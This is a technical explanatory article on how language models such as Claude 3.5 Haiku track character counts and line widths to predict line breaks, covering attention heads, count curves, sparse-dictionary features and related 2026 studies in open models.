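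Results from Llama-3.1-8B don't settle the question either. When Todd and colleagues fine-tuned that model on line breaking, its average error with only one to three earlier lines fell from 32.9 characters to 6.8. Those few lines must contain much more information about the width than the original model used. But part of the improvement may simply come from fine-tuning the model to assume that the text has a fixed width, since one or two lines alone give little reason to assume this.

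Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model could take the line width from the longest line or from a moving average, and a passage wrapped at 50 characters in which long words leave several lines short would distinguish the two. If its lines had 50, 38, 38 and 38 characters, the longest line would give a width of 50 and the moving average would give 39.5. At a count of 36, a model using the longest line would write an eight-character word and its space, while a model using the moving average would start a new line.

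## Building the count and deciding on the newline

Before the boundary heads can compare the line character count with the line width, the model has to build the count, and afterwards it has to use the result. In the attribution graph's brief summary, the model adds up token lengths at the start and combines the characters remaining with the next word at the end. Gurnee and colleagues call the counting the most complicated mechanism they studied. The final decision is much simpler, at least when the next word is a single token.

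### Where the token lengths come from

Each token's embedding stores the length the model has learned for that token. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters and ran PCA on the averages. The first three components capture 70 percent of the variance. In the first two, the lengths lie around a circle, and in the third they go up and down, so token length also lies on a small rippled curve.

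In layer 0, the dictionary has features for short, medium and long tokens. Their ranges overlap, and some very common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that each of these common tokens has its own feature, whose direction already includes the token's length.

Embeddings would likely carry length information even without wrapped text. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that short words tend to be frequent function words, while long words are more often rare content words. An embedding that reflects frequency or grammar therefore also reflects length. They trained probes to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a certain letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can use length as a shortcut. When Sato and Sasano gave the tokens with and without the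 letter the same mix of lengths, accuracy on the open model GPT-J fell from 88 to 84 percent, probably because the probes had been using length.

But other models may not represent length as neatly as Haiku does. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with words of three to nine letters. They placed each word in a sentence with no question about it and trained a linear probe to read the word's length from its own tokens. The probe did no better than a predictor given only the set of letters in the word. When they asked the models for the length and gave three worked examples, a probe at the end of the prompt beat the same predictor by 38 percentage points.

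This is a strict comparison, because words with more distinct letters are usually longer, so the set of letters already predicts much of the length. Acharya and colleagues also tested whole words, while the curve in Haiku is for single tokens. Their result doesn't contradict the one for Haiku, but we shouldn't assume that every model's embeddings contain a clean length curve.

### How an average can count

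Attention has to combine these lengths, but a head outputs an average rather than a sum. Suppose a head attends evenly to the tokens of the current line and copies their lengths. If each token has five characters, the head outputs 5 whether the line has three tokens or nine.

The heads get around this by using the previous newline as an *attention sink*, a token that receives the attention a head doesn't spend elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a toy head. Each token since the newline gets a fixed share of attention α, and the newline gets the rest. The head copies nothing from the newline, and from every other token it copies a vector v multiplied by the token's length. If the line so far has j tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_j, the output is

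(1 − αj) × 0 + α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j) v = αc v

where c is the line character count. So the average has become a sum, because the unspent attention on the newline contributes nothing.

The last line of the aluminum prompt reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". If we count the comma and each word or number as one token, the line has eight tokens, with 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters including spaces. The total is 42 characters. With α = 0.05, the newline gets 60 percent of the attention and the output is 2.1 v. The line "I am at the end of it now" also has eight tokens, but they are shorter and total 25 characters. The newline again gets 60 percent of the attention, but the output is 1.25 v.

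This toy head can handle at most 1/α tokens, here 20, because by then the newline's attention has dropped to zero. At 4.5 characters per token, that is about 90 characters, while Haiku can count to 150. Softmax also doesn't keep α constant by itself, since each new token normally takes a little attention from all the others. To keep α constant, the newline's score has to fall as the line gets longer. The output also always lies along the single direction v, so it has the resolution problems of any straight-line code.

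Attention sinks are common in language models, and Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require them. In one such task, a head has to output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all of its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. With ReLU in place of softmax, the weights don't have to add up to 1, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

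The proof explains why a softmax head needs a sink, a token to attend to when it has nothing to copy. It doesn't explain why Haiku's counting heads use the newline as that sink, but the newline has an advantage over the first token of the text, because its distance from the current token grows along the line and resets to zero at the next newline. When Haiku's heads attend to the sink, they also output a representation of a short line instead of zero.

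### Head L0H1, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues found five layer-0 heads that matter most for the count. One mainly attends to the previous token, and the researchers leave it out of their plots. The other four work similarly. Each attends only to the newline for the first s tokens of a line, then starts to spread its attention over the most recent tokens, up to r of them. Both s and r differ from head to head.

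From this, the head produces a rough estimate based on an average token length of about 4:

- If all its attention is on the newline, the line has at most about s tokens, so the head promotes counts around 4s.
- If none of its attention is on the newline, the line has at least s + r tokens, so the head promotes counts around 4(s + r).

The head then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are shorter or longer than average. Gurnee and colleagues found these effects in the head's fixed weights. They took the average embedding E_t of all tokens with t characters, passed it through the head's OV matrix and compared the result with the probe vector P_c for each count c:

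effect(c, t) = P_c · (W_OV E_t)

A positive value means that attending to a token of length t promotes the count c. The effects change direction at a token length of about 4.

The head they describe in most detail is L0H1, in layer 0. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight:

| L0H1 attends to | Counts it promotes | Counts it suppresses |
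|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Tokens of average length | About 40 | |
| Tokens under 4 characters | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
| Tokens of 5 or more characters | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

These numbers fit the rough formula. With s = 4, the estimate for a short line is 4 × 4 = 16, which is between 5 and 20. With r between 4 and 8, the estimate for a longer line is between 32 and 48, and 40 is in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues get 40 from about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces.

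In the aluminum prompt, the line is 19 characters long at the end of "element with atomic". That is only three tokens, so L0H1 attends to the newline and promotes counts from 5 to 20. At "called", eight tokens into the line, the head should have little or no attention left for the newline, so it defaults to 40. The eight tokens average 5.25 characters, which raises the estimate a little, and the correct count is 42. For "I am at the end of it now", the default would also be 40, but the tokens average only about three characters, so the correction favours counts from 10 to 35, which include the correct count of 25.

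While L0H1's attention is moving from the newline to the other tokens, its output mixes the two cases. With half of its attention on the newline, it promotes low counts and counts around 40 at half strength each. Once a line has passed about 12 tokens, the head can't detect how much longer it is, so it would still promote counts around 40 in a line with 100 characters. L0H1 therefore sorts lines into short and not short more than it measures their length, and the other heads do the same with different cutoffs.

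Token length also affects attention, since most of these heads attend more to longer tokens. A complete description of one head must include its cutoff, its range, its preference for long tokens and its correction, but a boundary head can be described with little more than an angle of rotation. Gurnee and colleagues used curves to see what the heads produce together, but didn't find a similarly short rule for how each head counts.

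### Why the sum bends

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer-0 head in the first three principal components of the count probes. Each head's output lay almost along a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs is a curve, as with the boundary heads. The sum curves because the heads' outputs change at different points in the line of text.

In an invented example with two heads, head A's output grows from 0 to 1 along a horizontal direction as the count rises from 0 to 40. Head B's output grows from 0 to 1 along a vertical direction as the count rises from 20 to 60.

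| Count | Head A | Head B | Direction in which the sum moves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Horizontal |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | Diagonal |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | Vertical |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | |

Each head's output moves along a straight line, but the sum of the two turns by 90 degrees. If both outputs grew at the same rate over the same range, the sum would move along a single diagonal. So several heads can build a curve only if their cutoffs differ, as they do in Haiku. With more heads and smoother changes, the corners disappear.

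Five exactly straight outputs can combine into a curve that spans at most five dimensions. The count curve after layer 2 needs about six, so the heads in layer 0 probably don't explain it fully. The heads in layer 1 read both token lengths and the estimate from layer 0. That estimate already lies on a curve, so a layer-1 head can produce a curved output without adding any curvature itself. The sum of these outputs is a more complicated curve, on which neighbouring counts are easier to distinguish.

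To measure the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues projected the summed outputs of the heads onto the count probes and took the highest-scoring count as the prediction. The five layer-0 heads reach an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, which leaves less than half as much variation unexplained. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would fall from about 11 characters to about 7.5.

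An error of 7.5 characters is still too large for the aluminum prompt, so these 11 heads can't account for all of the model's accuracy. Later layers sharpen the count further. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention had about four times as much effect on the count, but the MLPs' effect isn't negligible. The paper's argument that the model needs many heads to build the curve also assumes that the MLPs don't help, since an MLP can bend a straight input by itself.

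The evidence for this part of the account is attention patterns, fixed weights and the accuracy of the summed outputs. Gurnee and colleagues don't report removing individual counting heads to see whether the count shifts as their cutoffs predict. The division of labour between the first two layers may also be specific to Haiku, since a linear probe for the count never worked best in those layers in the open models T-Tech tested.

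The model seems to measure the length of each finished line in a similar way, by counting from one newline to the next, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues think the heads differ because the current token is itself a newline at that point. A head that attended to the latest newline would attend to the current token and measure a length of zero.

### A flat boundary for the final decision

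By the later layers, the boundary heads have produced an estimate of how many characters remain on the line. The model also needs the length of the next word. In the attribution graph, both feed into a break-predictor feature, but the graph doesn't show how the activations are arranged so that a single feature can compare them.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this arrangement about 90 percent of the way through the model. They averaged the activations over all tokens with 1 character remaining, then 2, and so on up to 15, and did the same for the length of the next token. PCA showed two gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

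If we ignore the curvature, it's easy to see why this helps. Let r now be the number of characters remaining and ℓ the length of the next token. Let u and w be two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each quantity. The relevant part of the activation is then

x = r u + ℓ w

and a feature that reads the direction w − u receives

(w − u) · x = ℓ − r

The line should break when this is positive. In the aluminum prompt, "aluminum" gives 9 − 8 = 1 and "tin" gives 4 − 8 = −4. The points where ℓ = r form a flat boundary, with the breaks on one side and the words that fit on the other. (Gurnee and colleagues print the condition for a break as i − j ≥ 0, where i is the number of characters remaining and j the length of the next token. With those definitions, it's actually the condition for the token to fit.)

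If the model stored both quantities along the same direction, the activation would hold only their sum, r + ℓ. The model then couldn't distinguish a nine-character token with 8 characters remaining from an eight-character token with 9 remaining, because both sums are 17. The two directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, since any two different directions would allow a flat boundary if there were no noise. But at an angle of 20 degrees instead of 90, the feature would need weights about four times as large to get the same ℓ − r, so noise in the activations would affect the result about four times as much. Opposite directions would be even better for this comparison, but the model could no longer read r or ℓ separately.

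The final decision is much simpler than the boundary heads' comparison because it depends only on which of two numbers is larger, and a sum and a threshold are enough to determine that. A boundary head responds most strongly at a particular distance from the limit, which no sum of a count term and a width term can do. A single flat boundary also can't reproduce the features that suppress a newline when the next token just fits, because they are active only in a narrow band of values of r − ℓ.

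Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the geometry by adding every average for r to every average for ℓ, which gives a grid of points that a plane divides correctly. This picture is less informative than it looks, because any two nearly straight, perpendicular lines would produce such a grid, and adding the averages leaves out any interaction between the two quantities.

The better test is on individual tokens in real data, where the same plane predicts whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Part of the error comes from using only three dimensions and part from Haiku's own mistakes about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a separate figure for close cases like "aluminum", which is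 only one character too long. They also don't report ablating this late subspace or substituting values in it, so we know less about whether the model uses it than we do for the character count.

### Words with several tokens, and several possible words

The flat boundary compares the space left on the line with the length of the next token, but the line break should depend on whether the whole next word fits. Suppose 8 characters remain and the next word is "counterclockwise", which the tokenizer might split into "counter" and "clockwise". The first token would fit, since it takes exactly 8 characters with its space, but the whole word takes 17, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues write that some further mechanism must handle such words, but that they couldn't yet see it.

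A similar problem arises when the model expects several possible words. Suppose 8 characters remain, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 each to a word that takes 12 characters and one that takes 3. The average length is 7.5, which would fit, but a newline is the right prediction half the time. An ideal model would work out the probability of each word, then move the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the newline. In this example, the newline would get the longer word's 0.5.

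Haiku doesn't seem to simply move probability from long words to the newline. If it did, the words that fit should keep their original probabilities. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, the two were quite different. The geometry instead suggests that the model uses the length of the most likely next word. How it handles several plausible words of different lengths is an open question.

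Geometry contributes least to explaining how the model chooses the word, which Gurnee and colleagues describe only with features. No continuous quantity connects "aluminum" with the other possible answers. They also don't trace how the model gets from the expected word to its length. The embeddings store the lengths of tokens the model has already received, but here it needs the length of a word that hasn't been written yet.

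### Distracting the heads with "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues then used what they learned about the heads to try to make Haiku misjudge a line. They call the result a "visual illusion", after drawings such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

They first looked at what the heads involved in counting do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. These characters appear in diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In the unified format that GNU documents, each block of changes begins with line numbers between two "@@" markers, followed by lines of the file. In such text, a newline isn't always the right place to start counting.

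The team predicted that "@@" would draw these heads' attention in ordinary prose too, so they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. The heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a newline.

To test whether any meaningless insertion would have this effect, they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same two places, half of which repeated one character. Most pairs moderately changed the newline's original probability of 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. Whether the two characters were the same made no clear difference. A few pairs strongly disrupted the prediction. Besides "@@", these included ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and a double backtick, most of which look like code or separators.

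The pairs that distracted the heads more also tended to change the newline's probability more. This correlation supports the account but doesn't prove that the distraction caused the change. A pair like "}}" might make the whole passage look like code, which could alter the heads' attention and, independently, make a line break at 50 characters less likely. A stronger test would leave the "@@" in the prompt, restore these heads' original attention patterns, and check whether the model predicted the newline again. Probing the count and the line width after the insertion would also show which had changed. Gurnee and colleagues report neither test.

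A second experiment gives more specific evidence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserted "@@" into one of them. The illusion worked here too, whichever option came first, and it depended on how much text followed the "@@". With invented numbers, suppose one piece has 20 characters before the "@@" and 10 after it, and the other has 15 in total. If the count restarts at the "@@", the longer piece seems to have only 10 characters, so Haiku should choose it as the shorter one. If 18 characters follow the "@@" instead, Haiku should choose the other piece. They found this pattern. A general confusion about code wouldn't explain why the answer changes with the length of the text after the "@@".

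The team found this weakness by checking which tokens the heads attend to in a wide range of texts. To do this, they needed to know which heads count characters and that these heads start counting from a newline, but not the shape of the curve.

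## What the geometric account simplified and what it did not

Gurnee and colleagues gave two explanations of how Haiku breaks lines. One describes features that raise or lower each other's activity, and the other describes curves that attention heads rotate and add together. QK attributions count here as part of the feature account, because they work with pairs of features and the team used them before finding any curves.

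| | Feature account | Geometric account |
|---|---|---|
| Variables found | Token length, character count, line width, characters remaining, expected next word | The same lengths and counts, but nothing for the choice of word |
| How a head compares lengths | Matching pairs of count and width features raise the attention score | The head's weights line up two curves with an offset |
| Parts needed for one boundary head | About 100 pair weights | Two curves and one offset |
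| Generality across widths | Each graph covers one prompt, and each feature covers one range of lengths | One rule covers all widths up to 150 |
| What it helped the team predict | Where to look for each quantity | That more boundary heads must exist, and the distances at which they respond most |
| Researcher time | Mostly automatic up to the graph, then slow work on the labels | Expensive, and practical mainly for known variables |

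The curves let us describe the relations between the variables more briefly. They didn't add any variables, since every length in the table had its own features before anyone drew it as a curve.

### What one rule replaces

The geometric account simplifies the boundary heads the most. With ten count features and an assumed ten width features, describing one head takes 100 pair weights, and describing three takes 300. The geometric account describes all three with one shared pair of curves and a single offset for each head.

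Some of this reduction does not depend on geometry. Suppose we sort both families by the length at which each feature peaks, and the weight between two features depends only on the difference between their positions in this order. That difference runs from −9 to 9, so the 100 weights take at most 19 different values. Someone could notice this pattern in a sorted table of the weights without drawing a curve.

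The geometric account also has to include a description of the curves. Listing the count curve's 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 numbers. Ten features can describe the same curve with roughly 90, of which 30 give the centres, widths and heights of their activation humps and 60 give their directions in the six dimensions. A formula made of sine waves could be shorter still, but it fits Haiku's curve only approximately. The geometric account is clearly simpler in its description of what the heads do with the curve.

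### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues call the two accounts dual, meaning that both are true of the same object. For the boundary heads, this follows almost entirely from algebra. Let f_p(c) be the average activity of count feature p at count c, and g_q(k) the activity of width feature q at width k. Let w_pq be the head's weight for the pair. Leaving out constant and error terms, the attention score is

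score(c, k) = Σ_p Σ_q f_p(c) g_q(k) w_pq = (W_Q x(c)) · (W_K y(k))

where x(c) and y(k) are the points on the two curves, as rebuilt from the features. The middle expression is the feature account and the one on the right is the geometric account. If the features rebuild the curves well, one account can't be right while the other is wrong.

A boundary head's score depends mainly on the difference k − c, and the curves make this simple rule easy to see. The rule is a discovery about Haiku and does not follow from the algebra. A head could in principle treat the 150 × 150 = 22,500 combinations of count and width in a much less orderly way, and the random head that the team tested showed almost no structure.

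Ringing can also be described either as ripples on the curve or as interference between the count features. The features interfere because their directions overlap, so each one slightly affects how the model reads the others.

The team used four descriptions of the character count: the features to get oriented, the six-dimensional subspace for interventions, the curve to understand how the model builds and transforms the count, and the 150 probes to study the heads' weights. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance in the average activations but only 82 percent in the probes' weights, so the descriptions closely match but are not identical.

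*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also supports the duality, starting from the features. It took twelve month-related features from a dictionary of 131,072 and revealed the geometric structure of the dates from how active the features were on different dates, without using their directions.

The curve may also be a more stable description than the individual features. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different dictionaries for the same Llama model, the individual feature directions matched only weakly, but the positions the dictionaries assigned to points on a given curve agreed closely. This matters less for Haiku's character count, since dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

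### The complexity tax

If both accounts are true, the case for the geometric one has to be that it is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues write that features break the model into many small pieces, and that stopping there leaves us with a needlessly complicated understanding of the computation, which they call a "complexity tax". They still value the feature account, because they consider any true and understandable description of a model's computation a real achievement, especially one that researchers can find automatically.

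They also don't think curves are the only way to reduce the tax. Researchers could arrange features in hierarchies, look for large-scale structure in the model's weights, or merge similar features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, proposes a clustering method that reduces the human work of grouping and labeling the nodes of a graph. But if we merged the ten count features into one box, the diagram would no longer show whether the count was 42 or 90. A curve also replaces ten parts with one, but it keeps the count as a position on the curve.

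Gurnee and colleagues write that geometry significantly simplified their interpretation, but this is a judgment, as they give no measure of simplicity. Their figures for the curve, such as the 95 percent of variance in six dimensions, measure how well it fits, not how simple the explanation is.

One partial measure of simplicity is *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a description of a set of data and correct its errors. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ordinary sparse dictionaries with *block-sparse featurizers*, which group their directions into small blocks. Only a few blocks are active on each input, but an active block can use all of its directions at once, so it can represent a position on a curve or surface. On a vision model, the blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did,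 and the resulting concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

This supports the general claim that separate directions describe continuous structure inefficiently. But Fel and colleagues measured how efficiently activations can be described, while the complexity tax concerns understanding a computation. Nobody has made the corresponding measurement for Haiku's boundary heads.

### Which gaps the curves filled

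The original attribution graph left out several things that the final explanation contains, and it would be easy to credit geometry with all of them. The gaps had different causes:

| What the graph missed | Why | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Why a head attends to the newline | The graph treats attention weights as constants | QK attributions |
| What happens at other counts and widths | The graph covers a single prompt | Synthetic text with known counts |
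| That ten count features measure one quantity | The dictionary splits a continuous variable | The curve |

Curves solve only the problem of a single variable being split across features. Without geometry, the team could still have learned that an attention head compares the count with the line width, which features it pairs, and how its attention changes as the line fills up. Plotting this for every width in the synthetic dataset would have given them a long but correct description of the comparison.

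The prediction of additional boundary heads is a less clear case. The team based it on curvature, but the ambiguity of a single head's attention could also have suggested it.

A graph of a single prompt is also limited because it includes only the features that were active before a researcher changes anything. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how well a graph predicts the effect of changing one feature on the features in the next layer. Li used small Pythia models and dictionaries that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token. Removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. On one pair of dictionaries, the typical prediction error was 74 percent of the true change, and it fell to 12 percent when Li selected the features again after the predicted change.

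Li doesn't discuss curves, but this problem would matter for a row of count features. The two count features in the aluminum graph cover counts from about 35 to 65. If we changed the count to 20, other features would become active instead, and the graph has no nodes for them. The problem was much smaller for a pair of dictionaries whose features fade in gradually from zero, so we can't assume that Li's error rates apply to Haiku. Li's remedy is to update the list of active features, which doesn't require a curve.

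### Why the curve came last

Gurnee and colleagues could sort the activations by line character count only after they had learned from the features that it was the right variable. They think they probably couldn't have reached the same clarity without the features.

The method carries over to other variables that are easy to calculate. In a set of 20 Markdown tables, the team found separate features for row number and column number. They then trained probes on larger tables and saw the same ringing and baseball-seam shape as for character counts.

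Gurnee and colleagues write that their approach takes a lot of researcher time, though they don't say how much, and is hard to apply to concepts that are difficult to put on a scale. They call the result "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that find such structures without researchers having to specify what to look for.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

To find curves automatically, one could start from an existing dictionary and work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues developed a theory of what such a group should look like. They assume an activation is a sum of a few points, each on its own curve or surface. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the curve is a straight ray.

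Suppose a curve needs n dimensions. A dictionary achieves *compact capture* if the same n or fewer features can rebuild every point on the curve with only a small error. A circle needs two features, and Haiku's count curve would need about six. All six would help represent every count, much as every place on a map needs both a latitude and a longitude.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder will use such a group if the group exists, the dictionary rebuilds the curve well, and the directions in the dictionary don't overlap much. The cosine similarity between any two directions has to be below 1/(2n − 1), which is 1/11, or about 0.09, for n = 6 dimensions. Haiku's dictionary probably doesn't meet this condition, since neighbouring count features point in similar directions.

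If a dictionary doesn't capture a curve compactly, its features *tile* the curve, each covering only a part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, which they call *shattering* and *dilution*:

| | Number of features | Active at one point | How the features relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About n | The whole group | They are active together |
| Shattering | Many more than n | One or a few | They mostly exclude each other |
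| Dilution | Many more than n | Several redundant features | Some are active together, others exclude each other |

They tested the theory on synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. Compact capture worked best when the dictionary could use about four features at a time. When it could use many more, it used them for redundant copies, which produced dilution. The dictionaries they trained on Llama-3.1-8B were also diluted, which they consider the worst of the three states for interpretability because the features have no clear organization.

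Haiku's ten count features don't fit neatly into any row of the table. There are slightly more of them than the six dimensions require, and two or three are active at a time. To help classify such cases, Bhalla and colleagues take the number of feature pairs that tend to be active together, subtract the number that tend to exclude each other, and divide by the number of all pairs. Ten features form 45 pairs. If only direct neighbours tend to be active together and all other pairs exclude each other, the score is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6, which points to shattering. If features two places apart also tend to be active together, the score is (17 − 28)/45 = −0.24, which is closer to dilution. These scores are illustrations, not measurements of Haiku, but they suggest that its count features are a fairly orderly kind of tiling. Researchers would have had a harder time noticing the pattern in a diluted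 curve.

### Searching for groups of features

To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active on the same tokens. They set s_a to 1 if feature a is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists originally used to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{a<b} J_ab s_a s_b + Σ_a h_a s_a)

The number h_a accounts for how often feature a is active overall. The coupling J_ab is positive if, given all the other features, a and b tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they have no direct connection.

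Negative couplings matter for tiled curves. A feature for counts around 20 and one for counts around 90 are never active on the same token, so a search for features that occur together would not connect them. The Ising model can connect them if they occur together less often than their overall frequencies would suggest. The researchers therefore group features by the size of their couplings, ignoring sign, and then check whether the activity within a group varies in only a few dimensions.

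The Ising method was compared with four others on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions, which earlier work had used for this purpose, failed to separate them. Features that tile a curve don't have to point in similar directions, even if Haiku's neighbouring count features do.

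When the researchers ran the search on a whole dictionary for Llama, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Gurnee and colleagues had asked for this kind of result, where nobody has to name the variable beforehand. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method unreliable, since many features respond to a mixture of things, and describe it as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

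Other attempts to group features have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used simple correlations to group a driving model's features into four clusters. The clusters were formed without labels, yet they matched the planned route (straight, left or right) with 98.3 percent accuracy and also reflected the car's speed. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram report trying both correlations and Ising-style couplings on their vision-model dictionaries "without great success".

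Their tests on synthetic shapes point to one reason. They scored each method by R², the share of a shape's variation that it recovered:

| Method | Shapes occur independently | Some shapes tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Features grouped after training, best method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping helps a good deal, but it can merge two concepts that often appear together. For example, in text wrapped at 150 characters or less, a count of 140 means that at most 10 characters remain. A search based on joint activity could therefore group the last count features with the boundary-detecting features, although the model needs to keep these quantities separate.

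Learning the blocks during training avoids this step. Fel and colleagues' method recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation in their own synthetic shapes, while an ordinary dictionary recovered about 53 percent. They also found that the well-known curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an older vision model, all read from one continuous curve, much as Haiku's count features do.

But Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks can split a shape too. Two blocks often covered different dimensions of the same shape, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. Their blocks had three dimensions, so Haiku's count curve, which needs about six, would need at least two blocks.

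A block also has no label. Even if the Anthropic team had started with a dictionary that contained the complete count curve, they would still have had to work out what changes along it, just as they had to work out what the separate count features represented.

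## Tests in other models in 2026

In three 2026 studies, researchers looked for parts of Haiku's line-breaking mechanism in open models. One group also tried to improve a model's line breaks by making its count curve more regular.

### Which open models can break lines

T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a newline. Gemma 2 models got 71 to 78 percent right, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got 61 to 68 percent. GPT-2 XL got 19.7 percent, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8 percent. Size did matter within the Pythia family, where the 160-million-parameter model got 36.1 percent.

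T-Tech suggests that the gap between families comes from their training data, because some models may have seen far more wrapped text. This is plausible, but T-Tech didn't compare models that differ only in their data. The test also used a single width, about twice that of a typical plain-text email, so GPT-2 might do better on shorter lines. The score covers only the places where a line should end, so predicting newlines too often doesn't lower it.

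### Count curves in open models

T-Tech then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. At the layer with the best probe, it averaged the activations for each count and ran PCA on the averages.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
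| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |

In every model except GPT-2, the averages form a smooth curve in order of count. The best layer is never one of the first two, whereas a probe in Haiku already reached 0.985 after layer 1. The curves also seem simpler than Haiku's, which needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance. But Haiku's averages came from text at 28 different widths, so its figure describes something slightly different from the figures for the other models.

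Models with better probe scores don't always break lines more accurately. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but little more than half its accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B has a weak probe score although the whole Gemma-3 family breaks lines well. One reason is that a model also needs the line width and a guess at the next word. Another is that a linear probe's score can be too low when the curve is strongly bent.

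Because every line has a width of 150, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so neither probes nor averages can distinguish the two. T-Tech's curves could therefore partly represent the distance to the end of the line. The Haiku team could separate this distance from the count by using many widths.

T-Tech also searched public sparse dictionaries for features whose average activity varies with the character count. Many peak around a particular count, like Haiku's count features, including one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features are spread over almost the whole line. Automatically written descriptions of these features often sounded plausible, but T-Tech found they missed the connection with position. The Haiku team also had trouble seeing this connection from text examples, and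 both teams found it by plotting feature activity against known counts.

T-Tech checked whether the features and the curve match by projecting the averages onto the space that the selected feature directions span. For Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly coincided with the original. This is a weaker test than the one on Haiku, which rebuilt the curve from how active the features were, because the dictionary could contain the right directions even if the features' activities didn't trace the curve.

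### Countdown heads in a larger Llama model

T-Tech didn't examine how a model compares the count with the line width. Dunefsky and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the Haiku study, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger Llama model that Meta trained to follow instructions. They started with a different task, asking the model, for example, to write a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". The model almost always gets the length right for targets below 11 words, and its median error is under four words for a target of 24.

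The researchers copied activations between prompts that asked for different lengths to find where the model stores the target length. In a phrase like "10-word", the number is followed by the token "-word". Replacing the activations at this token at any layer from about 4 to 18 made the model much more likely to produce the final word at the other prompt's length. From layer 19 on, the replacement had almost no effect, so heads in layer 18 had presumably read the target by then.

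Only heads 24, 28 and 30 in layer 18 copied a noticeable amount from "-word" to later tokens. Head 28's copying peaked fairly early in the sentence, head 24's in the middle and head 30's right at the end. Dunefsky and colleagues call them *countdown heads*.

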